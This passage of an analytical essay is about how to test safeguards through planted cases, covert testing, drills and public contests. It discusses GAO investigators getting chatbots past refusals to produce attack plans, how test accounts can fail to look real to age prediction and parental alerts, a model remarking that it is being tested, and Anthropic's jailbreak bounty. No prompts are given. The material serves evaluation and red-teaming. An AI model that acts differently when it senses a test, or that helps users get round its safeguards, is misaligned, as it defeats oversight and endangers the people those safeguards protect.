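4. At the end of the month, the tester reveals the list. The company opens the log entries for those 200 messages, and the tester checks them against the published hashes.
5. The tester publishes how many requests there were of each kind, how many the company caught and how many its reviewers recognised as tests.

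The company should hash each entry separately, with random characters added so that nobody can guess its contents, and then publish one hash of all those hashes. It can then reveal the planted entries without exposing what its users wrote. A planted message that is missing from the log counts as a miss.

Outsiders should give more weight to the catch rate than to the estimate of real misses, unless the tester can also inspect a random sample of the reviewers' decisions under a confidentiality agreement. The 95 percent catch rate comes entirely from requests the tester sent, but the estimate of 30 misses also depends on the company's count of 570 real requests. If the company reported only 285, the estimate would fall to 15.

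### Withdrawing the planted cases

Planted cases can do damage if nobody removes them. Simon Fraser University relays a warning to software engineers that faults they insert for a test may stay in the program. Houston had to keep its test fingerprints and DNA profiles out of the national databases police use to find suspects. It searches the fingerprints only in a local database, where they belong to fictitious people, and screens out test DNA profiles by checking them against an internal list of staff and purchased samples.

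The main danger for an AI company is that a reviewer believes a planted threat is real and somebody calls the police or an invented teenager's parents. The company could prevent this by asking the tester whether the case was planted, after the reviewer has decided but before anybody acts. It would first have to publish the hash of the reviewer's decision, so that the answer couldn't influence it. An automatic service would have to answer within seconds, because a real emergency can't wait for the tester to read an email. If the service doesn't respond, the company should treat the case as real.

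The service would tell the company which planted requests it had caught, but not which it had missed. The company would then recognise the accounts behind the caught requests, so the tester should use each account only once. The company must also remove the planted requests from its statistics. In the worked example they are 190 of the 760 confirmed requests, so leaving them in would overstate the number of dangerous users by a third.

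The model may answer planted requests that the filter misses, so the tester has to store or delete those answers securely. The tester should not plant a request if the answer would be dangerous even if only the tester saw it. This makes the planted requests milder than the worst real ones, and the tester should say so when publishing the catch rate.

### Stale cases and tired reviewers

A planted request becomes less useful with each use, because the company may train its filter on it or reviewers may remember it. Airports reuse their false weapons heavily. In the study of unrealistic images, each had appeared an average of about 375 times in a year. A tester can check whether requests have gone stale by mixing old and new ones of similar difficulty. If the company catches 99 percent of the old requests and 90 percent of the new ones, the old ones are probably stale, and only the new ones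 should count.

Reviewers may also recognise new test requests if they all come from day-old accounts and have perfect spelling. Houston's gift cards are a cheap way to find out whether they do, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts unusually watchful for tests. A reviewer looking for tests may examine every case more closely than usual, or dismiss a real threat as another test. The company should therefore require reviewers to make the same decision whether or not they suspect a test.

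Planted requests add to the reviewers' work. If the queue already contains 570 real requests and 1,000 false alarms, 190 planted ones make it 12 percent longer. Houston set its 5 percent target to avoid overloading its analysts. Reviewers who rush to clear a longer queue may miss more real requests.

When dangers are rare, planted cases may change the catch rate they are meant to measure. In the earlier example, a filter blocks about 1,010 messages, of which fewer than 10 are harmful. A reviewer sees a harmful message about once in a hundred, and when targets were that rare in Wolfe's experiment, people missed 30 percent of them. After the tester adds 190 planted requests, about 17 percent of the queue is harmful. The reviewers will probably become more alert and catch a larger share than they did before the test. Their performance may decline again after the tester leaves.

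The company could avoid this by planting requests all year round, so that the test conditions are also the normal ones. The reviewers would keep the benefit of the extra practice, at least for dangers that resemble the planted ones. If that is too much work, the tester can plant a few requests a week and combine the results over many months, but then the company has to wait longer to learn that its catch rate has dropped. The company could also have a second person review each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

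## Sending in unannounced testers

A covert test doesn't need the company's cooperation, whereas planted cases work best with it, because somebody has to keep the logs and open them at the end. The tester poses as an ordinary user and records what happens, and the people who run the safeguard find out about the test only afterwards. Shops, banks and restaurants have long paid for such visits, known as mystery shopping, to learn how their staff treat customers when no manager is watching.

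### What a mystery shopper prepares

Mystery shoppers work from a script because, if they chatted freely, the company would reply that another tester might have got different answers. A script for testing whether the invented company's chat app gives crash diets to teenagers might contain one plainly worded request and one fixed follow-up if the app refuses, after which the tester ends the conversation. Without a fixed end, a stubborn tester would find more failures than one who gives up early, and nobody could compare their results.

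The tester also needs a persona, such as a 15-year-old who uses the app on a phone in the late afternoon, mostly to ask about homework. The persona has to cover everything the safeguard might take into account. If the app estimates users' ages from how they write and when they are online, a registered birthday isn't enough.

Before the first visit, the tester decides what will count as a failure and how many failures are too many. For tobacco, American law sets both. Under the Synar Amendment of 1992, each state sends under-age customers into a random sample of shops without warning, and no more than 20 percent of the shops may sell to them. A sale is easy to recognise, but people can disagree about whether an answer amounts to a crash diet. The tester might count any plan below a set number of calories a day as a crash diet, and have two people grade the answers without knowing which account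 received them.

A single visit is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a black customer hears that a flat is no longer available, the agent may be discriminating or the flat may be gone. To tell which, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has sent matched pairs of testers, one white and one from a minority, with equally good finances, to ask about the same advertised homes. In its 2012 study, which used more than 8,000 pairs, black renters learned of 11.4 percent fewer homes than white renters did.

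The diet test can use pairs too. The tester sends each of 100 requests twice, from two accounts that differ only in the user's registered age. In 20 pairs only the adult gets a crash diet, in 5 only the teenager does, and in the other 75 either both get one or neither does. If age made no difference, each of the 25 mismatched pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about once in 250 tries. The app therefore almost certainly treats teenagers differently. It may still give them many crash diets, because both accounts may have got one in many of the 75 matching pairs.

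The tester should send both requests in a pair at about the same time and in random order, since the company may update the app overnight. Each account should also ask for something harmless, such as a vegetarian dinner. If the app refuses that too, it may have blocked the account, and the tester can't treat the account's other refusals as evidence of how the app handles diets.

Finally, the staff must not know about the test in advance. In 2006 the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, sent airport staff an email that warned of possible covert tests and described the testers. A checkpoint that does well after such an email may have recognized the testers from their description, and could still miss a real bomb.

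### Airport checkpoints and DNA orders

In June 2015 the television network ABC reported leaked results from the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA. Undercover testers tried 70 times to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints and succeeded 67 times. One tester set off the metal detector, but the officers who then patted the tester down missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head the same day.

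Three catches in 70 attempts is about 4 percent, though allowing for chance, the true rate could be between 1 and 12 percent. The European officers who looked for false weapons on X-ray screens did far better, but those images tested only the officers. The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that the checkpoint failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error.

John Pistole, the TSA's former head, had argued in 2013 that the testers in this kind of test knew the agency's procedures and could hide things better than the best terrorists. If so, the 4 percent figure underestimates how often a checkpoint catches an ordinary attacker. The result is still strong evidence against any claim that checkpoints stop people who know how they work.

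A test of DNA suppliers had a similar outcome. Many companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms before they ship it. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 sent the fragments.

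A supplier that ships a disguised order may have screening that the disguise defeats, or no screening at all. A tester could tell these apart by also sending an undisguised order as a control. The average refusal rate across suppliers also matters less than it did for tobacco shops, where each refusal makes cigarettes a little harder for teenagers to get. Even if 37 of the 38 suppliers had refused to ship the fragments, a patient buyer could still have got them from the remaining one.

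### Four chatbots and two attack scenarios

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested AI chatbots in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators randomly assigned the four most used platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) to the scenarios, two to each. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they tested each platform once.

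*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more detail from the full report. The investigators opened individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, including academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each follow-up on the last answer. A test would end once the platform produced information that looked usable, or after 24 working hours without any.

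In every test, the platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators bypassed them each time with what GAO calls common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved a bomb in a vehicle, one involved a drone, and one involved firearms. All four named specific targets, and two gave an exact date and time. GAO withheld the prompts and the instructions, and did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

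GAO then checked the plans by visiting suggested locations and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged all four good enough to plan and carry out an attack. Brinsa reports that GAO considers a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack would succeed.

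GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new, but the platforms put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. A control would make that comparison more precise, such as a second investigator given the same task and the same 24 working hours, but with a search engine instead of a chatbot. If the second investigator also produced a viable plan, the chatbot would have added little.

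### Whether the safeguards failed

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, said that the safeguards "didn't work" because the investigators got the information they wanted. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies were not fully in control of their products. Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) reported that the safeguards had failed to stop the investigators from developing plans. GAO's written report is more restrained and says that the prompts triggered the safeguards and that the investigators circumvented them. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of 11 news outlets, found that the outlets differed on which of these two facts to put first.

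The two versions agree on the facts but concern different claims. The refusals show that the safeguards were on, and the prewritten prompts suggest that the safeguards catch at least some ordinary dangerous requests. They did not stop people who tried to get past them. According to Mascaro, Anthropic does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

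Anthropic also told GAO that it assumes any single protection can be defeated and therefore uses several layers. But a layer can act too late. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the test, and that two others deleted parts of the conversations a day later, for reasons GAO could not determine. A late suspension may stop the user from getting a second plan, or lead the police to the first, but the user already has that one. Covert testers should therefore record when each layer acted, as well as whether it did.

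How well the safeguards appear to work in the companies' own figures depends on what one counts. According to Walsh, one company sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and replies that steered towards something less harmful. He remarked that this almost showed off the safeguards. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, about 99 percent of the responses were acceptable, but the single conversation they came from ended in a viable plan.

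These figures are compatible. If each message has a 0.9 percent chance of getting a bad answer, a user who sends 325 independent messages has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. They can also build a plan from answers that each look acceptable alone. A company that claims to resist attackers should therefore count failures across whole conversations.

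One test per platform provides little evidence of how often any one of them would fail. Let q be the probability that an investigator who uses GAO's methods for up to 24 working hours gets a plan from a particular platform. One success in one try has probability q, so by the usual 5 percent convention it rules out only values of q below 0.05. A platform that resists 19 such investigators out of 20 could therefore still have failed its one test by bad luck.

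The four tests together are much stronger evidence. If all four platforms were that good, and the tests were independent, they would all fail only once in 160,000 tries. Even if the average platform gave way to half of all such investigators, all four would fail only once in 16 tries. At least some of the platforms must therefore be fairly easy to get past with GAO's methods, though we can't tell which from the report. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the written report describes its sample as not statistically significant. That matters for estimating rates or ranking companies, but a single success is enough to show that such plans were obtainable.

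Nobody can rank the companies from these tests, because GAO gave the companies different scenarios and hid their names. Anthropic still objected to the comparison. The tests are also out of date. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. They may well have, but only repeating the tests would show whether the improvements are large enough.

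Anthropic also said it could not verify GAO's findings, although ABC News reports that GAO shared them with the companies on request. A tester can reduce such disputes by keeping complete transcripts, with the time of each message and the name of the account. After the test, the company can look for the same conversations in its own logs.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026 when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. It saw the launch as a natural experiment, with the earlier results as the control. Its testers checked that their accounts had the new mode, then sent the same prompts again from the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in all.

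Such a comparison cannot separate the new mode's effects from those of anything else that OpenAI changed in the same weeks, such as the model itself. Testing accounts with and without the mode on the same day would have been a stronger control, and this was possible in principle because OpenAI introduced the mode gradually.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told NPR that answers to teenagers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. The institute had set a pass mark of 95 percent for five severe harms, and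 ChatGPT missed it on three.

OpenAI replied that its own, larger data showed that more under-18s were seeing hotline information. This does not answer the criticism, because the institute was measuring the share of crises in which ChatGPT gave the referral. The number of under-18s who see hotline information, like a count of blocked messages, can rise because ChatGPT recognises more crises or because more teenagers have them.

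The sharpest dispute is about the alerts to parents. The testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on them for up to an hour, but no alert came. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of conversations about such topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on the seriousness of what a teenager says.

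OpenAI said that linking takes several hours to become active and that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). An account with weeks of history has probably also been linked for weeks, so the difference between the two groups fits either explanation. To separate them, testers would need accounts that differ in only one respect:

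| Test account | Alert if only activation matters? | Alert if only history matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Linked an hour ago, no sensitive history | No | No |
| Linked three weeks ago, no sensitive history | Yes | No |
| Linked an hour ago, weeks of sensitive history | No | Yes |
| Linked three weeks ago, weeks of sensitive history | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows would settle the question. Siegel told NPR that several of the silent accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period, which puts them close to the second row and counts against OpenAI's explanation. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of accounts. If there were five, the alerts could work up to 45 percent of the time on accounts like these, and all five could still have stayed silent by chance. With 30 silent accounts, that limit would fall to about 10 percent.

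Even if OpenAI is right, a parent would want to know that the alerts do nothing for the first few hours. Some parents may link the accounts because of something that happened that day. The marked test alert proposed earlier would show them when the protection had started.

Some of the other disagreements are about what the safeguard is supposed to do. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is meant to guide pupils towards an answer instead of giving it. The testers found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting one word from the message box, and OpenAI told Fried that it had intended this. A clear statement from OpenAI of what parents can enforce would resolve that dispute in a way that more testing cannot.

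Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. The institute says that it alone decides what to publish. One would expect money from OpenAI to make the verdict milder, but the verdict was "unacceptable risk". Money from OpenAI's competitors could make it harsher. A test that somebody with other funders can repeat protects readers better.

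### Making a test account pass for a real one

The dispute over alerts shows how an honest test of a working safeguard could go wrong. A shop assistant sees only the customer, but an AI company may know how old an account is, what its owner has asked before and when they are usually online. If the safeguard uses any of this information, a test from a new account shows only how it treats new accounts.

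OpenAI's age prediction is an example. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and told ChatGPT repeatedly over many days that they were 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. According to the institute, those signals include the age of the account, the hours when someone is active and the topics they discuss. A tester who works from nine to five and talks only about suicide and self-harm looks unlike most 13-year-olds on nearly all of these signals.

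| Feature of a real account | What a hurried tester does instead | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a parent for weeks | Links it the same afternoon | Alerts are not active yet |
| Mostly homework and small talk | Asks only about dangerous topics | The filter sees a pattern no teenager shows |
| Used after school and at weekends | Uses it in office hours | Age prediction takes the user for an adult |
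| On the free plan, in the phone app | Pays for access or uses a programmer's interface | Different filters may apply |
| Keeps the default settings | Turns off the chat history | Safeguards that use past conversations have nothing to read |

Errors like these can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. For example, a company might watch new accounts more closely because spammers use them, so a tester with new accounts would see more refusals than a long-standing user would.

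Realistic accounts take time to prepare. If a tester wants 30 accounts that are three weeks old, each with ten minutes of ordinary conversation a day, somebody has to produce 105 hours of conversation. A program could write most of it, as long as the messages don't arrive at suspiciously regular times. Before the test starts, the tester should also check and record each account's settings, and confirm that the feature is active wherever the app shows this.

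The model may also detect a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought somebody was testing it. A melodramatic request with perfect punctuation and every relevant detail in the first sentence may therefore get a more careful answer than a teenager's "cant do this anymore". Testers could ask teenagers to read the script and point out anything nobody their age would write, much as analysts at the Houston laboratory explained how they had recognised its made-up cases.

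### Permission to pose as a user

Covert testers usually break the rules of the product they test. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 forbade users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy of 2025 forbade jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. Asking for authorisation warns the company, but testers who don't ask may lose the account, and possibly the records in it, or receive a letter from the company's lawyers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertisements on the site.

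American law protects some testers who lie about who they are. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* that a black tester who received false information about available flats could sue, even though the tester never meant to rent one. In 2020 a federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who created fictitious profiles on job websites to look for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether this policy covers somebody who asks a chatbot for a crash diet, since no computer's security is at stake. None of these protections stops a company from closing a tester's account.

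*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. A company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to punish them by closing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). To avoid picking its own critics, the company could let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour.

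If the company keeps the technical promise in a covert test by exempting a list of accounts from suspension, it knows which accounts belong to testers. It also switches off a safeguard for those accounts, because suspension is part of what stops a real attacker. One solution is for a university to hold the list and for the company to suspend test accounts as it would any others. When the test is over, the university reveals the list, and the company restores the accounts and their records. A suspension during the test then counts as a success for the safeguard, and the tester loses nothing.

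Companies also worry that real attackers will call themselves researchers once caught. To address this, before sending the first message, the tester can deposit the script, the pass rule and the dates with the university and publish a hash of them. Anyone who produces a research plan only after being suspended would get no protection.

A safe harbour should also have limits. A tester who pretends to be a suicidal teenager may take up the time of OpenAI's human reviewers, who could otherwise be looking at a real case. The university could limit testers to a small number of such conversations, spread over several weeks. As with planted cases, the university would tell the company which cases are tests before anyone sends help. It could also leave requests whose answers would be very dangerous to experts who work with the company's knowledge.

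## Staging demonstrations, drills and public challenges

Staged tests have witnesses, whereas covert tests require everyone else to trust the testers' account of what happened. In a demonstration, the owner triggers the safeguard in front of an audience. In a drill, the people who would respond to a real emergency rehearse their response. In a public challenge, strangers are invited to try to defeat the safeguard, usually for a prize. All three make good publicity, but they can also make an audience more confident in the safeguard than it should be.

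### Otis and the cut rope

In May 1854 the American inventor Elisha Otis exhibited a hoist at the Crystal Palace in New York. He rode up on the platform and cut the rope that held it. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis’ “Improved Elevator”* checks this story against reports from the time. A New York newspaper and a British trade journal confirm that Otis cut the rope himself, repeatedly. There is no evidence for the cry of "All safe, gentlemen, all safe" that many histories add.

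The platform ran between two wooden uprights with ratchet teeth on their inner sides. While the rope was taut, it held a set of pads clear of the teeth. When the rope went slack, a stiff spring pushed the pads into the teeth and stopped the platform. Otis's son later recalled that orders for hoists began to arrive in early June.

Spectators had good reason to be impressed, because broken ropes did kill people. Elevator World's *The Other Otis Legend* cites figures from 1848 in which broken ropes and chains caused 89 of 415 deaths in British mines. Otis exposed himself to that danger by standing on the platform when the rope was cut, and anyone in the hall could see whether he fell. It made no difference that he chose the moment, because the spring worked the same way whenever the rope was cut.

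It mattered that he chose the machine, because a new hoist in an exhibition hall is weak evidence about one that has spent five years in a dusty warehouse. Cutting the rope also tested only one kind of accident. If the engine lowered the platform too fast while the rope stayed taut, the pads would not catch the teeth. The reports don't give the number of cuts, but by the rule of three, even thirty safe stops would not rule out a failure rate as high as 10 percent.

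### The ADE 651 bomb detector

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to point at explosives up to a kilometre away. It had no power source, and the box was empty. Its British seller, James McCormick, was sentenced to ten years in prison. In *R -v- James McCormick*, the sentencing judge, Hone (2013), put sales at over 7,000 devices, at prices from $2,500 to $30,000. Each cost less than $50 to make. The judge attributed soldiers' belief in the devices partly to McCormick's salesmanship and partly to fraudulent promotional material. ASIS International's *Detecting a Fake* (2013) also cites bribery and buyers' fear of looking stupid if they admitted they didn't understand the explanation.

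An Iraqi general's demonstration in 2009 shows how such a device can seem to work. Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* describes how Jehad al-Jabiri, who was responsible for combating explosives at the Interior Ministry, challenged a New York Times reporter to try one. The general put a grenade and a machine pistol on a desk in plain view. The antenna didn't point at the weapons in either of the reporter's two attempts, but it did every time a policeman held the device. The policeman knew where the weapons were, and a slight tilt of the hand was enough to swing the antenna. People can make such movements without noticing, which psychologists call the ideomotor effect, so the policeman may have been sincere.

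*If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better* (Sutherland, 2014) describes trials in which a University of Cambridge team hid explosives without telling the detector's operator where they were. After many attempts, the detector, the ADE 651, had done no better than chance.

A Lebanese official ran a more revealing test, in which soldiers used three detectors to look for TNT in one of five boxes. One detector was complete, one had no detection card, and one had a disconnected cable. All twenty soldiers failed, and the complete detector did no better than the two disabled ones. The disabled detectors would have been useful even if some soldiers had succeeded, because finding the TNT just as often with a disconnected cable would have meant that something other than the detector was guiding them.

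Results at checkpoints were less clear. When the antenna pointed at a car without explosives, the police could blame perfume or the driver's gold fillings. According to ASIS International, when a bomb got through, people first looked after the injured and searched for the culprit, and didn't necessarily ask why the detector had missed it.

For several years, the magician James Randi's foundation offered $1 million to McCormick or anyone else who could show in a simple controlled test that the device worked. McCormick never took up the offer. Outsiders have good reason to doubt a product when its owner turns down that much money for a short test that a working product would pass.

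### Letting the doubter choose

The person who doubts a safeguard should choose when to test it and which case to use, and nobody who operates the safeguard should know either in advance. The general chose the weapons himself and put them where the policeman could see them, but a doubter would have hidden them. At Otis's elevator demonstration at the Crystal Palace, a spectator could have loaded the platform and given the signal to cut the rope.

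Blind tests can also settle arguments that expert opinion can't. Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors* quotes Dale Murray, an American who tested the Mole, a forerunner of the ADE 651. Murray was confident the Mole was ridiculous but still ran a careful double-blind experiment because he expected some people to remain unconvinced without one.

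If an AI company's own engineer types a dangerous request on stage and the app refuses, the audience learns little, because the engineer may have tried fifty requests that morning and picked one that worked. The company could instead let a sceptic write twenty test requests about velmorite, a made-up forbidden crystal, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to ask for a recipe or for something innocent. If the app's decisions had nothing to do with the content, it would get all twenty right only about once in a million tries. An app that blocked everything would get roughly half of the requests wrong.

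The company could also run the same requests through a second copy of the app with the filter switched off. The model behind the filter has no training to refuse velmorite questions, so the second copy should answer them all. If it also refuses to give the recipes, the audience can't tell whether the filter was what blocked them in the first copy.

Even if the safeguard blocked ten recipes out of ten, the sample would be so small that the miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. A demonstration chosen by a doubter is good evidence that the safeguard can do what its owner says, but not good evidence of how often it does.

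### What fire drills measure

Many safeguards need people to act after an alarm sounds. A fire drill includes those people, unlike a demonstration of the alarm alone. McGill University's *Emergency Evacuation Drills* lists three purposes for its yearly drill in each occupied building: to check that sirens, strobes and voice systems work, to train occupants to leave, and to let evacuation teams rehearse.

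A working alarm may have little effect, and testing only the siren would not reveal how long people delay after hearing it. In an unannounced drill at an underground station, evacuation took up to 9 minutes when passengers heard only an alarm, according to *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*. With spoken announcements, staff directions or information on screens, it took between 1 and 7 minutes. In *Exploratory Qualitative Study of Fire Preparedness Among High-rise Building Residents*, people from one tower block said they spent three minutes or more looking for further signs of a fire after hearing the alarm.

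McGill tells building directors the date and time window of each drill, and they tell everyone inside. The warning doesn't affect how the sirens work, so the drill still tests them fairly, but it is a poor test of how quickly people react to a surprise. *F.A.S.T*, a paper about evacuation software, reports on two drills at a school. In one building, the first pupil came out 16.2 seconds after the alarm in the first drill and 5.2 seconds after it in the second. The pupils may have learned from the first drill, or some may have been waiting for the alarm. The last pupil left after 60.5 seconds in the first drill and 56.5 in the second, so the faster start made little difference to how long the building took to empty.

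Unannounced drills are more realistic, but hard to keep secret once the marshals know. They may also teach people to ignore alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses game theory to model how unannounced drills could make people less likely to follow instructions later. It concludes that organisers should weigh this risk against the benefits. The model shows how the effect might arise, but doesn't measure how large it is in a real office.

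Researchers know little about whether drills improve real evacuations. For *The Future of Evacuation Drills*, Gwynne, Amos and colleagues (2020) consulted 30 experts from five countries and found limited evidence of lasting training benefits. In *A scoping review and bibliometric analysis of methods for fire evacuation training*, Menzemer, Ronchi and colleagues (2023) identified 73 sources but could draw only qualitative conclusions because the studies measured performance inconsistently. Drills may still have benefits that nobody has measured properly.

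Drill times are also a doubtful guide to real evacuation times. *Where Drills Differ from Evacuations* (Kinateder, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared 93 planned drills with 23 unplanned evacuations of Canadian office buildings and found differences in timing and in reported total evacuation time. Drills often take place in favourable conditions, with every exit open, and may leave out people with medical problems or essential jobs. Gwynne and colleagues also object to judging a drill only by its total time. A building may empty fast enough even though people ignored the procedure, and then nobody can tell whether the plan worked or the occupants were lucky. They argue that organisers should decide whether a drill is for training people or assessing them, because doing both at once takes resources that organisers often lack.

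### A drill for dangerous conversations

An AI company that promises a human response to dangerous conversations could practice that response with drills. For the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents, planted cases would measure how many dangerous messages the company catches, while a drill would measure how long an alert takes to pass from the filter to the reviewer to the parent, and where it gets stuck.

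An outsider would choose the hour and send a message from a prepared account linked to a parent's phone that the outsider holds. The outsider can then time the whole response without relying on the company, which supplies the times in between from its logs. Two drills might produce these invented results:

| Time since the message | Announced, Tuesday 2 pm | Unannounced, Sunday 3 am |
|---|---|---|
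| Filter flags it | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Reviewer opens the case | 4 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Reviewer decides to alert the parent | 10 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Alert reaches the phone | 11 minutes | 104 minutes |

The filter took the same time in both drills, and the reviewer took 6 minutes in one and 8 in the other. Nearly all the extra delay came from a case waiting in a queue because too few people were on duty. Adding a reviewer to the night shift might therefore help, whereas improving the filter wouldn't. The total time alone would not have shown this, which is why Gwynne and colleagues want organisers to examine what happens during a drill.

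The company should run announced drills first, to train reviewers and find steps that fail. It should then run unannounced drills and publish only those results as evidence of its performance. Some drills should include a deliberate fault, such as an out-of-date phone number or a crashed review tool. If the company also promises to call the police, the drill must stop before the call unless the police have agreed to take part.

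### Bramah's lock

A public challenge is meant to attract people who will think of cases that the planners of demonstrations and drills did not. For decades, the London firm founded by the locksmith Joseph Bramah displayed a lock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs, who was in London for the Great Exhibition, took up the challenge and opened the lock after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. The firm complained about the conditions but paid him the 200 guineas.

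Before Hobbs started, the unclaimed prize showed only that nobody had yet combined enough skill with enough time to open the lock. His successful attack was more informative because it showed that opening the lock took him 51 hours. A burglar rarely has that long, so customers could reasonably go on trusting the lock to protect a house for a night.

### Schneier's case against contests

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) that contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security and that their rules are usually unfair. Researchers who study a cipher normally assume that an attacker knows everything about it except the secret key, and they consider any weakness worth reporting. A contest may give entrants only an encrypted file and pay only for recovering the full text. The designers of the FEAL cipher ran a contest like this in the mid-1980s.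 No one won, but researchers later broke the cipher repeatedly by other methods.

Nobody controls the work in a contest. If ten people spend 100 hours each, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same things, and they may not be competent.

Schneier also thinks prizes are rarely good incentives. At $125 an hour, his conservative rate for a competent codebreaker, $10,000 pays for 80 hours, which is not enough even to read through the code. The codebreaker may find nothing or come second, and has to trust an unfamiliar company to judge the result fairly. Schneier compares these contests to offering $10,000 to anyone who steals a book from his home. An unclaimed prize would not show that the home is secure, because perhaps no burglar heard of the offer, or one broke in, looked around and decided to return when there was something more valuable to take.

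Schneier allows exceptions. He offered $10,000 for the best criticism of his own cipher, Twofish. The design was public, and a criticism could win without breaking the cipher.

### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic has run both a closed and a public contest to test the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In the closed one, invited attackers had two months to find a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. However, that version of the filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

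The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days after it opened, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another entrant's jailbreak to be borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had lasted only five days, the company could truthfully have announced that nobody had won.

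Schneier's complaint about unfair rules applies more to the closed contest than to the public one. Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. But in the public challenge, Anthropic published how many people passed each question and paid for wins that weren't universal. The entrants couldn't inspect the filters, but most people who attack a commercial chatbot can't either. The entrants also had advantages over real attackers, because they could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. The grader was imperfect, but Anthropic found that an improved version would have changed only 0.26 percent of the results.

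The quality of the work is harder to judge. The 13,960 people who tried the system spent an average of about 45 minutes on it, so most can't have tried for long. Anthropic's main figures therefore count only the 339 who passed at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of about 11 hours each. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those hours went into the same few tricks.

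The challenge attracted more work for its prize money than Schneier would have predicted. At his 1998 rate, 3,700 hours of expert work would have cost about $460,000, and Anthropic had offered $30,000. The entrants must have come largely for other reasons, such as curiosity or reputation, as Hobbs probably did. Some of the best attackers may still have stayed away because they could earn more elsewhere.

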